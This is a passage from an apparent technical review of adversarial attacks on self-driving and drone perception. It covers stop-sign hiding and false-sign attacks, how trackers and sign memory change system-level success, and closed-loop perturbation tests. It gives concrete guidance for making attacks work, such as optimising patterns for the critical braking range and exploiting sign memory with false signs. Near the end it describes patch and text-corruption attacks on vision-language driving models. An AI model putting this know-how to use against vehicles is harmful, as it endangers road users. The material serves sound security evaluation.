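*MirrorGuard* (2026) reports a more demanding test, though of a check within lidar alone. The defence detects mirror phantoms by their unusually dark laser returns, which are 0.14–0.17 times as bright as the background at the same range. In the test, the attacker had full knowledge of the defence and roughly doubled the phantoms' brightness. The check still identified the phantom in all 18 simulated drives, and its recall, the share of phantom data it caught, was 82% in simulation and 89% on real recordings. However, the brightened phantoms were still only about a third as bright as the background, so an attacker who mirrored a much more reflective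 object might get past the check.

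## Stop-sign attacks run through a complete driving system

Cao and colleagues were unusual in showing that their altered traffic cone caused a crash in simulation. Shen and colleagues reviewed 63 self-driving attacks and defences and found that only 16 (25.4%) had had any system-level evaluation. The share was 7.4% for camera object detection, compared with 100% for research on attacking drones and 94% for research on attacking speech recognition. Part of the reason is probably that a self-driving research car costs about $250,000 and a simulator needs a lot of adapting before it can run an attack.

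Stop signs were the most common target, but none of the reviewed papers had tested a stop-sign attack on a complete driving system. Shen and colleagues therefore ran three published attacks through a simulated complete system at 10 to 30 mph. Two never made the car run the sign. The third, ShapeShifter, never did at 15 mph or above. At 10 mph it succeeded in every run on two versions of the system, but in none on a third version that also looked up the sign on a stored map.

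The tracker explains why speed mattered. It deleted the sign's track only after 40 missed frames, or two seconds, so the attack had to hide the sign for two seconds before the car reached the point where it must brake. A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop. If the tracker takes T seconds to delete a track, the sign must stay hidden from a distance of about

D = vT + v²/2a

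The simulated car braked at 3.4 m/s², which makes D 12 metres at 10 mph, 20 metres at 15 mph and 53 metres at 30 mph. ShapeShifter hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 metres, but in only 60–74% within 30 metres.

### Filmed signs and a simulated car

Several of the same researchers then ran a larger test with printed signs, reported in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). They picked the most effective published attack for each of four detectors: YOLO versions 2, 3 and 5, and the slower Faster R-CNN. They could not get the code for any of the attacks, so they rebuilt two, RP2 and FTE, and used sign images from the inventors of the third, SIB. Their version of RP2 succeeded 61.0% of the time in the original outdoor test, close to the 63.5% its inventors had reported.

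The test had four steps:

1. They printed each sign at full size, put it at the roadside and filmed it with a phone in nine distance bands, from 45 metres down to 4. Earlier tests had moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car in its lane doesn't do.
2. They ran the films through the detector and recorded how often it found the sign in each band, using at least 400 frames per band.
3. In a driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign. For each frame, the software either passed the sign's true position to the tracker or dropped it at random, at the rate measured for the car's current distance.
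4. A Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and standard controllers drove the car. Crossing the stop line counted as a violation.

Each combination of attack, detector and speed (25, 30 or 35 mph) had ten runs, each from a different starting position. The test is closed-loop in a limited sense. Braking changes the car's distance from the sign and therefore the detection rate, but the detector never processes a new image.

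The attacks fooled the detectors in about 45% of frames on average and caused no violations at all.

### Misses that would have happened anyway

Much of that 45% was not caused by the attacks. Wang and colleagues calculated it as a plain average over the nine bands, so a frame in which the sign was too far away to detect counted as a successful attack. The table compares their figures with the same average for an ordinary sign, calculated from their published detection rates.

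| Detector | Attack | Ordinary sign missed | Altered sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% |
| YOLOv3 | FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| YOLOv5 | FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 0% | 5.2% |

YOLOv2 never found even an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, which helps make RP2 look like the strongest attack here. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this work as evidence that an attack with over 70% misdetection can leave the complete system unaffected. That is literally true, but in this case the attack had very little effect for the later stages to compensate for.

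### The distances where a miss matters

Wang and colleagues give braking distances of about 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph, which correspond to hard braking at 6 m/s². At the same deceleration, the braking distance at 25 mph is about 10 metres. An attack can cause a violation only if the car has no track of the sign when it reaches the braking distance for its speed.

The published attacks were weak just before that point. At 30 mph, the decisive stretch is from 20 to 15 metres, where YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames. Apollo's tracker deletes a track after only six consecutive misses, but at that detection rate the chance of missing six given frames in a row is below one in a million if the misses are independent.

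This led Wang and colleagues to define a system-critical range. It runs from the distance at which the detector begins to find an ordinary sign down to the braking distance, the last point at which the car can start braking and still stop in time. They argue that misses outside this range have almost no effect on what the car does.

The near edge is less firm than the far one, because a car that is already braking can lose the sign and speed up again. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) worked out a similar case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. If the car accelerates for 0.48 seconds when it should be braking, starting about 20 metres away, even emergency braking comes too late. *RACF* (2026) describes trials of this kind of attack. After the detector had found the sign reliably, a patch covered the sign for 0.5 to 3 seconds while the car was braking.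 An attack counted as strong only if the patch covered at least 90% of the sign.

A drone-warning system also has a critical range. If a drone flies at 20 metres a second and the crew needs 15 seconds to respond, the near edge of that range is 300 metres. If the camera can first make out a drone at 800 metres, a painted pattern has to work between 800 and 300 metres, where it covers few pixels. Its effect at 50 metres, a convenient test distance, hardly matters.

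### Redesigning the attack

The inventors of the original attacks wanted patterns that worked at many distances, so they optimised over many image sizes of the sign. They drew every size within a range equally often. A camera on an approaching car doesn't record every size equally often, as a simple pinhole camera model shows. A sign of real width L at distance D, seen through a lens of focal length f, has an image of size

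s = fL/D

Suppose the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at constant speed v while the camera takes η frames a second. By the time the sign is D metres away, the camera has taken F = (η/v)(D₀ − D) frames. Replacing D with fL/s gives

F = (η/v)(D₀ − fL/s)

and the number of frames per unit of image size is the derivative

dF/ds = ηfL/(vs²)

The frequency of a given image size therefore falls as one over the size squared. For example, the sign's image grows from one unit to two between 40 and 20 metres, and from two units to four between 20 and 10 metres. The car spends twice as long on the first stretch, but sampling sizes uniformly gives the second stretch twice the weight. Thirty simulated approaches at 25 mph produced a distribution much like the formula's.

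Wang and colleagues instead drew each size sᵢ with probability (1/sᵢ²)/Σ(1/sₖ²) and used only sizes that occur within the critical range. The 1/s² rule would also hold for a drone flying straight at a fixed camera, but not for a drone crossing the view or a camera that zooms to keep its target the same size.

A separate simulation shows why restricting the range helps. When Wang and colleagues optimised RP2 for signs between 30 and 416 pixels in size, it hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4–5 metres but in at most 1% between 10 and 20 metres. When they limited the sizes to 30–100 pixels, success fell to 6.7% at 4–5 metres and rose to 68–81% between 10 and 20 metres. A single pattern apparently can't work equally well at every distance, so the attacker does better by not optimising for the last few metres.

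Wang and colleagues then printed new signs and repeated the full test. The table shows the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | New size weights only | Restricted range only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
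| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

With both changes, the average is about 70%. The single violation behind the 10% figure occurred only when the objective included an extra term that makes the pattern smoother. Without that term, FTE hid the sign from YOLOv5 in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and at 25 mph the car always stopped.

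The average leaves out three combinations of detector and speed, because Wang and colleagues counted only those in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. A car using YOLOv2 at 35 mph, for instance, would have to start braking 20 metres from the sign, before the detector finds even an ordinary one.

For RP2, violations went from none to every run, while the overall component-level success rate rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%. Within the critical range, the component-level rate, averaged over the bands from 5 to 20 metres, rose from 33.1% to 84.6%. Without the nearest band, which lies inside the braking distance at 25 mph, it rose from 45% to 94%.

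The critical-range rate also predicts violations better when comparing attacks. The original RP2 had an overall rate of 71.2% but caused no violations, while the redesigned FTE on YOLOv5 had a lower overall rate, 62.3%, but caused violations in about 60% of runs. Their critical-range rates, 33.1% and 57.4%, are in the same order as their violation rates. Across all the versions tested, those with critical-range rates below 40% caused violations in at most 15% of runs on average, and those above 50% did so in at least 60%.

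Salay and colleagues had proposed measuring detectors this way for ordinary safety testing, counting only the misses that could contribute to a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses their template and treats a missed car as hazardous only if it is inside a marked region of interest.

### How much depends on the simulation

The simulator dropped frames independently of one another, but real misses probably cluster. Salay and colleagues illustrate the difference with two causes of error. Rain can disturb each frame independently, while a car with an unusually reflective surface causes the same problem in every frame. A painted sign seems more likely to cause repeated errors, as the reflective car does.

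The risk can depend heavily on how missed detections are spread across approaches. In the paper's worked example, a tracker drops a stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses and a crash needs five more, so the detector must miss the vehicle in at least 14 of at most 55 frames. If it misses 6.7% of frames independently, that many misses occur on about one approach in 87,000. If the misses are concentrated on a few approaches, this could happen on one in 15.

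Simulated driving also suggests that the clustering of missed detections matters. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) replaced Apollo's perception with a random process that lost track of the vehicle ahead for gaps of varying length. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. Gap length mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if every gap was short.

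Clustering of missed frames within the same approaches would probably move the stop-sign rates away from exactly 0% and 100%. YOLOv3 missed the SIB sign in 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If those misses all came from the same approaches, the sign would stay hidden through that stretch on about one approach in ten, instead of almost never. The redesigned FTE hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 94% of frames in the same band, so with the same clustering the detector might find the sign throughout on 6% of approaches, and the car might stop. The redesigned attacks would still come out well ahead.

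Each combination also had only ten runs, and a car that runs the stop sign one time in ten would often show no violation in ten runs. All ten runs used the same detection rates, taken from footage filmed in sunshine, so more runs would not show how the sign performs on another road or in rain.

The finding that published attacks cause no violations also depends on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the test of FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three trackers and two braking rates. Each cell shows violations for the original attack, then for the redesigned one.

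| Tracker settings | Braking at 6.0 m/s² | Braking at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo: 4 frames to create a track, 6 to delete it | 0% → 100% | 20% → 100% |
| Autoware.AI: 3 to create, 5 to delete | 0% → 90% | 50% → 100% |
| Research tracker: 4 to create, 40 to delete | 0% → 100% | 40% → 100% |

At the gentler rate, the car has to start braking about 36 metres from the stop line, where even the original attack hid the sign almost completely. The slow deletion rule gave little protection, probably because the tracker often had no track to delete yet. But YOLOv5 found an ordinary sign in only about half the frames at 30–35 metres and a quarter at 35–40 metres. Wang and colleagues give no violation rate for ordinary signs at this braking rate, so the attack may not have caused all of these violations.

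The finding also does not extend to every kind of target. Wang and colleagues tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors. The original pattern led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version in 82%. Some of the increase may be chance, since collisions for YOLOv2 at 25 mph rose from two runs in ten to five although the detection rates had hardly changed.

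The tests used no real car, and the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Shen and colleagues had earlier checked the same simulator against 20 real drives towards a ShapeShifter sign, and found an average correlation of 0.75 between the detector's confidence in the simulation and on the road. This supports the simulator only moderately, because a detector's confidence tends to rise as any sign gets closer, which produces some correlation by itself.

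Newer simulator tests put the adversarial pattern in the scene itself. The simulated images then determine how misses cluster, so testers don't have to assume that misses are independent. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) does this with patches adjusted for the simulator's lighting and camera resolution, then records whether the car leaves its lane or its route. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which studies pedestrians carrying adversarial patterns, reports detection and the car's behavior separately. It counts how often the driving model detects a stop sign instead of pedestrians, and treats an attack as successful only if the car comes to a complete stop.

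## Attacks tried on four production cars

The 2023 stop-sign study simulated a car that ran open-source software. Production cars run software that outsiders can't inspect, and researchers rarely tested attacks on these cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an early test in which altered speed-limit signs, designed without access to the system's internals, consistently fooled a commercial car.

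Wang and colleagues (2025), including several researchers from the 2023 study, ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried published sign-hiding attacks on four production cars at 5 mph, testing 30 combinations of car and altered sign three times each. The attacks worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28, a success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models the attacks were not made for.

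Three failures in a row are weak evidence about a single combination, because an attack that works half the time fails three times running in one case out of eight. All 28 together are much stronger evidence. With 2 successes in 30, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. The range should be somewhat wider because the combinations share cars and attacks, but 51.6% is still well outside it.

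The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), announced that cheap attacks can hide signs from some vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others. The tests on the four cars support only the claim about hiding signs, and only for two combinations.

### A memory tied to a place

Published success rates for sign attacks usually count frames, while the car tests counted whole runs. These two counts could differ sharply because, as Wang and colleagues found, three of the four cars kept signs in memory. When a sign was shown for one second and then removed, the car still had it in memory 60 seconds later, and cleared it only after passing the place where the sign had been.

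This memory depends on the car's position, whereas the trackers in the earlier cases count missed frames. That suits traffic signs, which don't move and which a passing truck may block from view. It also means that once the car has recognised a sign, at any point on the approach, hiding the sign achieves nothing, however long the attacker keeps it hidden.

The low test speed probably made it harder to hide the signs from the cars. A car takes 18 seconds to cover the last 40 metres before a sign at 5 mph, compared with 2.6 seconds at 35 mph. A camera recording 30 frames a second gives the slow car about 540 frames in which to recognise the sign and the fast one about 77. A car at 5 mph also needs less than a metre to stop, so it can still stop in time if it detects the sign in the last few metres. The redesigned attacks of 2023 were not meant to hide the sign at that distance and would probably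 fail in such a test. Some of the signs that failed to fool a car at 5 mph might therefore work at normal road speeds.

### Hiding a sign and inventing one

Storing detected signs in memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. The false sign needs to be detected only once, while an attack that hides a real sign must succeed every time the car could detect it.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an attack that fools the detector in 50% of frames. If the attack is meant to hide a real sign, its system-level success rate is 0%, because the car detects the sign in the other frames and stores it. If it is meant to create a false sign, the rate is 100%, because the car registers the sign in one of the successful frames.

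They turned this reasoning into two system-level metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, which create false signs. The calculation is simple if the opportunities are independent. Let pᵢ be the chance that the attack works at opportunity i. Then

- chance of hiding the sign throughout = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- chance of a false sign being accepted at least once = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

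With ten opportunities, a hiding attack must work 93.3% of the time at each one to succeed on half of all approaches, while a false sign must work only 6.7% of the time. With a hundred opportunities, the required rates are 99.3% for the hiding attack and 0.7% for the false sign.

The 50% example assumes that the car stores a sign after one detection. If the car instead needs two detections in a row, and the attack works in every other frame, the car never stores the real sign, so hiding succeeds 100% of the time. It never stores a false sign either, so the result is the opposite of the one in the example, even though the frame-level rate is the same. The memory test showed that a one-second view is enough for the car to store a sign, but one second can contain 30 frames. To predict the system-level rate, a tester needs to know how many detections the system requires and how they must be spaced.

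A surveillance system that stores the positions of stationary objects would have a similar asymmetry. Camouflage on a parked missile launcher would have to work every time the aircraft passed, while a decoy would have to be mistaken for a launcher only once. But unlike a stop sign, a launcher can drive away. A long memory then helps the enemy because the system keeps the wrong position for longer. Shortening the memory to avoid this makes hiding easier again.

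### Whether the memory explains the failures

Wang and colleagues suggest that the memory may be a major reason for the low success rate, but their results fit this only partly. If the memory were the main protection, the car without it should have been the easiest to fool. Yet that car resisted every attack, and both successful combinations involved a car with the memory.

Four cars are too few to rule the explanation out, since the car without the memory may have used a neural network to which none of the attacks transferred. But poor transfer could also explain the failures on the other cars. To fool a car with the memory three times out of three, an attack has to hide the sign at practically every opportunity, so the two successful attacks must have transferred almost perfectly to that car's network. The 28 failures could include attacks that hid the sign in most frames as well as attacks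 that never hid it.

Later measurements suggest that poor transfer alone could be the cause. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested a false stop sign made with SIB, one of the attacks in the 2023 study. It fooled YOLOv3, the detector it was made for, in 98.6% of 1,000 digital images, but its success rate on seven other detectors was between 0.5% and 20.4%. These tests involved no memory, which would have helped a false sign anyway.

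To separate the two causes, a tester would need the detector's output for every frame as well as the system's final output. A car's display shows only the final output. A military buyer could require the supplier to record both.

### Transferred attacks and adapted ones

The attack patterns tried on the four cars came from other models, and nobody adjusted them after seeing how a particular car responded. The 6.67% therefore measures how well existing attacks work on unfamiliar systems, which helps in judging the threat from someone who downloads a pattern and prints it. It is weak evidence that the cars would withstand an opponent who prepares for one system, as the attackers in the camera-processor experiments did.

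An attacker could buy the same car and adapt the pattern to it. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, note that a user can see on the dashboard how the car reads a manipulated sign. That is not enough for their own attack, which projects a pattern onto a sign with an infrared flashlight and requires the classifier's output probabilities. An attacker might get these through a debug interface.

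Working from the dashboard alone would be slow, and having to clear the memory between trials would make it slower. If each trial took two minutes, the 5,000 queries that Sitawarin and colleagues allowed for one image would take about a week of continuous driving. Feeding images directly to a bought or captured unit would avoid most of this delay.

The memory can also distort test results. If a car has recently seen an ordinary sign at the test site, a hiding attack may appear to fail because the earlier sign is still in memory. A false sign left in memory could make the next attack appear to succeed. Wang and colleagues recommended moving the car away from the site after each trial and checking that the memory is empty.

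### White-box results under the new metrics

Wang and colleagues also applied their metrics to white-box attacks on public detectors, where the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and poor transfer can't explain a failure. The success rates of some hiding attacks fell to 6.6% or less. A system with this kind of memory could therefore defeat a hiding attack that fools its detector in many frames, even if the attacker knows the detector completely.

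These rates were calculated, not measured on cars. The attacks were also designed to do well on average over many views, which is the wrong aim against a system that remembers a sign once it has detected it. Suppose a car has three opportunities to detect a sign as it approaches. An attack that works 100%, 100% and 10% of the time at those opportunities averages 70% but keeps the sign hidden for the whole approach only 10% of the time. An attack that works 70% of the time at each opportunity has the same average but keeps the sign hidden for the whole approach 34% of the time.

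An attacker who knows about the memory would try to maximise the product of the pᵢ, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. The derivative of log pᵢ is 1/pᵢ, so an extra percentage point raises this sum about nine times as much where the attack works 10% of the time as where it works 90%. The optimisation therefore concentrates on the distances and angles where the pattern is weakest. The low rates apply to existing attacks, and an attack optimised for SysHA might do considerably better. Its task would still be harder, since a low success rate at one distance or angle can ruin the whole approach.

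### False signs on two production cars

Ma and colleagues tested an attack called DiffSign on real cars. It uses an image generator to produce patterns that look like logos or street art but that a detector classifies as a sign chosen by the attacker. In a survey of 121 people, 21% mistook the pattern for a real sign.

They printed the patterns as posters 60 cm across and drove two production cars past them, ten times for each scenario, with the poster either in front of the car or off to the side. After each pass, they moved the car away to clear its memory. An observer in the back seat counted a pass as a success if the dashboard or central screen displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning. The attack succeeded 97% of the time.

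The gap between 97% and 6.67% fits the asymmetry, but DiffSign not only creates signs instead of hiding them, it also transfers much better than older methods, which may explain part of the gap. A pattern optimised on YOLOv5 fooled seven other public detectors 42% to 100% of the time in digital images. Measuring the asymmetry alone would require testing hiding attacks and false signs made by the same method on the same cars.

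In footage of the posters, the false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue, by the same reasoning as in the 50% example, that a memory would raise the system-level rate to 100% even at night. This remains a prediction because they tested the cars only on a sunny afternoon and without the stop sign.

A car can show a sign on its dashboard without changing how it drives. In a driving simulator, DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs, while false stop signs made by older methods never did. A false sign needs to work only once, but early enough to affect the car's decision. The detector recognised the SIB pattern only within about 15 metres, which was too late, but recognised DiffSign from as far as 30 metres.

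### Commercial cameras and commercial drones

Some tests use cameras from commercial products but not the products' own detection software. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied how flashing emergency lights affect car detection, after 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They recorded video with the cameras of seven driver-assistance products, including a Tesla Model 3, and ran it through four public detectors. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence in a parked car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated and fell below 0.4 in three of the four detectors. Adding a tracker did not solve the problem.

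These results show that the light can degrade a real product's images enough to disrupt a public detector. They don't show how the products' own software would respond, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not explain the crashes. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights.

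Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella attack on complete commercial person-following drones, and it too relied on transfer. They used two kinds of pattern. One resembled a standing person and held the tracker's box at a fixed part of the umbrella. The other had a nested design that kept shrinking the box as the drone came closer. In white-box tests, an operator carried a home-built drone towards the umbrella, following the tracker's output. Only the nested design brought the drone within half a metre, and it did so every time.

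The nested design transferred worse, averaging 4.0% on trackers it was not made for, against 13.1% for the design without nesting. The umbrella that worked on the commercial drones had the human shape. In ten flights, it brought the DJI Mini 4 Pro within 6 metres three times and never within half a metre. An attacker with access to that drone's tracker could have used a nested design made for it, which might have pulled the drone much closer.

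## The same disturbances tested on a model, on vehicle hardware and on the road

The testers of the four production cars could see only the final output on the dashboard. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a research car whose software they controlled, so they could measure the same disturbance at several levels. They collected 41 ways to degrade camera images and 31 ways to degrade lidar data, including noise, blur, fog and distortion, and applied them in three settings:

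1. At model level, they disturbed recorded sensor data and compared the system's output with its output on the original recording.
2. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, they replayed the recording through the car's own computers and disturbed it as it played, to see whether the disturbance software could keep up.
3. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, they disturbed the live sensor data while a full-size Volkswagen Passat drove itself along a street at 20 km/h. These tests were closed-loop.

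The stop-sign simulator study had dropped detections at random. Here the car's real software processed every disturbed image.

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving systems. The first was an end-to-end network, which turned a camera image into a steering angle with no hand-written stages in between. The second, Autoware Mini, was a modular lidar system. It removes the points that belong to the ground, groups the rest into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and plans a path around the boxes. Its perception uses geometric rules and no neural network.

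### Results at each level

The recording lasted 128 seconds and contained 3,840 images and 640 lidar point clouds. For the camera system, Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the mean squared error in steering-wheel angle, with the angle in radians. It exceeded 1.0 for only eight of the 41 disturbances, but 40 caused at least one error of more than a sixth of a turn of the wheel, and 17 caused at least one of more than half a turn. For the lidar system, they measured the share of its original detections that remained. Fourteen of the 31 disturbances removed at most 10% of them.

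The hardware tests excluded 5 camera and 11 lidar disturbances that were too slow to run live. Of the rest, 15 of 36 camera disturbances and 16 of 20 lidar disturbances made the car fail at one or more strengths. The table shows some of the largest mismatches. Its figures for recorded data are averages over all strengths.

| Disturbance | On recorded data | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: JPEG compression | Squared steering error 0.35 | Oversteered at the three highest of five strengths |
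| Camera: pixelation | Squared steering error 0.10 | Oversteered at the highest strength, after 72% of the route |
| Camera: high-pass filter | Squared steering error 0.10 | Collided at the highest strength, after 96% of the route |
| Camera: raindrops | Squared steering error 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest strength |
| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three strengths |
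| Lidar: uniform noise on single vehicles | 97% of detections kept | Collided at all three strengths |
| Lidar: fewer laser beams | 75% of detections kept | Collided at two of three strengths |
| Lidar: random thinning of points | 74% of detections kept | Completed the route at the highest strength |

A car that completed the route could still drive badly. Under histogram equalisation, which spreads out an image's brightness levels, the car completed the route at the highest strength, but its steering was the jerkiest of any completed camera test.

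Offline results had some predictive value. The rank correlation between offline error and failure on the road was 0.56 for the camera system and 0.40 for lidar, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five worst camera cases offline were among the five worst on the road. This is limited evidence because they drove only 119 runs, about one for each combination of disturbance and strength, so dozens of combinations must have tied for the highest failure rate.

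### Why the recordings misled

Averages can hide a short, large error. Suppose a disturbance adds half a turn of the wheel (3.14 radians) in 1% of images and has no effect on the rest. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 3.14², or about 0.10, the same as for a constant error of 18 degrees. In this recording, 1% is 38 images. If they are consecutive, the error lasts 1.3 seconds, while the car travels seven metres. Pixelation had an average error of 0.10 and a largest single error of 2.94 radians.

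The lidar measure has a similar weakness, because it counts the detections that disappear but does not record when they disappear. On the road, Lambertenghi and colleagues saw detections of vehicles disappear and reappear from one frame to the next, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. The measure also does not count false detections, so noise that created phantom obstacles would not have lowered it.

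A recording provides no feedback, because the next image is the same whatever the network does. On the road, a steering error moves the car, and the next image shows the street from a position the network may not have been trained on. If a steady error bends the car's path by a curvature c, the car drifts sideways by about cd²/2 over a distance d. A barely noticeable curve with a radius of 400 metres (c = 0.0025 per metre) moves the car 0.5 metres sideways over 20 metres and 2 metres over 40. Feedback can also reduce the error, if the network detects that the car is off-centre and steers it back. A disturbance can therefore be more or less harmful on the road than in a test on a recording.

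A test in a real car includes this feedback only if the car acts on the model's predictions. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran gradient attacks on live data in an Audi Q8 and moved the end of the predicted path by up to about eight metres. The car never followed these predictions, so they did not affect what its sensors recorded next. A fixed camera that watches for drones also has little of this feedback, so recorded data should predict its behaviour better than that of a drone steering by its own camera.

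Timing is the other difference. The camera delivers an image every 33 milliseconds and the lidar a point cloud every 200, and a disturbance can't run live if it takes longer than that to compute. One published snow simulation averaged 36 seconds per point cloud. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore wrote fast approximations of bad weather, in which a point at distance d is kept with probability e^(−αd), where α sets the strength. With their fast fog, 77% of detections remained, compared with 88% and 95% for two slower, more detailed fog models. The fast fog caused a collision at every strength, but because it was harsher than the models it replaced, this result doesn't show how the car would cope with real fog.

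A disturbance can also do harm by delaying the data. The uniform noise on single vehicles took 115 milliseconds on average to compute, and the car moved 0.6 metres in that time. Delay alone can't explain the collisions, because a lidar disturbance that cut out regions of the point cloud took just as long and the car completed the route. A control run with the same delay but undisturbed data would separate the effect of the delay from that of the noise.

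Such controls matter even more for optimised attacks. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, a small robot car computed a ten-step gradient attack on its own processor while driving. Processing time rose by 3,360% and the frame rate fell by 68.5%, so some of the steering error may have come from the delay. An enemy who painted a pattern in advance would not cause this delay. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (Al Islam and El-Wakeel, 2026) showed that delay alone can cause failures. A robot car controlled over a network, with unaltered images, stopped at all three stop signs when the delay was 100 milliseconds and at none when it was 150.

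### One street and no attacker

None of the 72 disturbances was an optimised attack, so the study provides little evidence about adversarial robustness. It does show that model-level error can be a poor predictor of the whole system's behaviour. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for running optimised attacks in simulation, on vehicle hardware and on real cars, including commercial models, but reports no results from it.

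All the driving took place on one 450-metre street with three curves, no lane markings and no junctions, and the steering network had been trained on the same street. Failures from different disturbances clustered at the same few places, such as the middle of the route for the camera system and an early stretch for lidar, so another street could have produced a different ranking.

Single runs are also unreliable. When Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the original steering network three times on a wet road, the car finished once, left the road once and collided once. The collision under the high-pass filter is therefore weak evidence, since it happened near the end of a single run. The result for JPEG compression is stronger evidence because the car failed in three separate runs.

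The wet-road runs were part of a test of whether training on disturbed images helps. In real conditions (a wet road, mud on the windscreen, raindrops and sun glare), the original network completed one of 12 runs and the retrained network completed all 12. The original network failed every run with real raindrops, although it had handled simulated ones at the highest strength. The longer route in real weather may partly explain this difference, but the simulated drops were probably also too mild. The retraining used random disturbances, so the result does not show whether the network would resist an attacker.

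### Whether one network loses the filtering

In the earlier cases, trackers and hand-written rules absorbed many of the detector's errors. The steering network has no such stage, so one bad image can turn the wheel. However, the modular lidar system failed under a larger share of its disturbances than the steering network did. These shares are not directly comparable, because the systems used different sensors and faced different disturbances, but hand-written stages did not guarantee protection.

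In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a closed-loop simulator. They disturbed the cameras but no other sensors. One attack simulated the blur that sound waves can cause by disrupting a camera's image stabiliser. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each collision or traffic violation.

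| Images blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Transfuser's score of 36 corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles, when fewer than one image in ten was blurred. A tracker like those in the stop-sign study would have tolerated a single missed frame. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which constrains the network's commands. The controller also made Interfuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time even without an attack.

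These scores come from one 1,130-metre route and vary erratically. Transfuser scored 100 when simulated electromagnetic interference of medium severity disturbed every fourth image, but 22 when it disturbed only every 11th. Interfuser scored 100 under three of the 18 attack settings, which is higher than its score with no attack. Chance may explain the smaller differences, but the collapse under constant blur is too large for that.

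Filtering over time would also help less against an attack that works for several seconds. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put adversarial patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards. Three vision-language driving models recommended the attacker's action in 73.5–76% of frames. The failures lasted six to eight consecutive frames on average, which would be three to four seconds at the paper's half-second sampling interval. But Fernandez and colleagues scored the recommended action in each frame, so these are component-level rates even though the paper calls the experiments closed-loop.

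Simple hand-written processing stages can still help when a neural network does the driving. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text instructions given to Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models with odd capitals, scrambled words and stray characters. On recorded data, trying many corruptions let them change the older model's path in 34% of cases. In closed-loop simulation, random corruption at each step succeeded in 72% of runs. Feedback probably explains part of the increase, but the closed-loop test also counted an attack as successful if the car strayed far enough during any short stretch of the run. On recorded data, a small program that cleaned up the text before the model read it reduced the success rate of attacks on the model's written reasoning from 84% to 43%. The researchers did not test an attacker who chose corruptions that survive the cleaning.

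### A gradient from the image to the path

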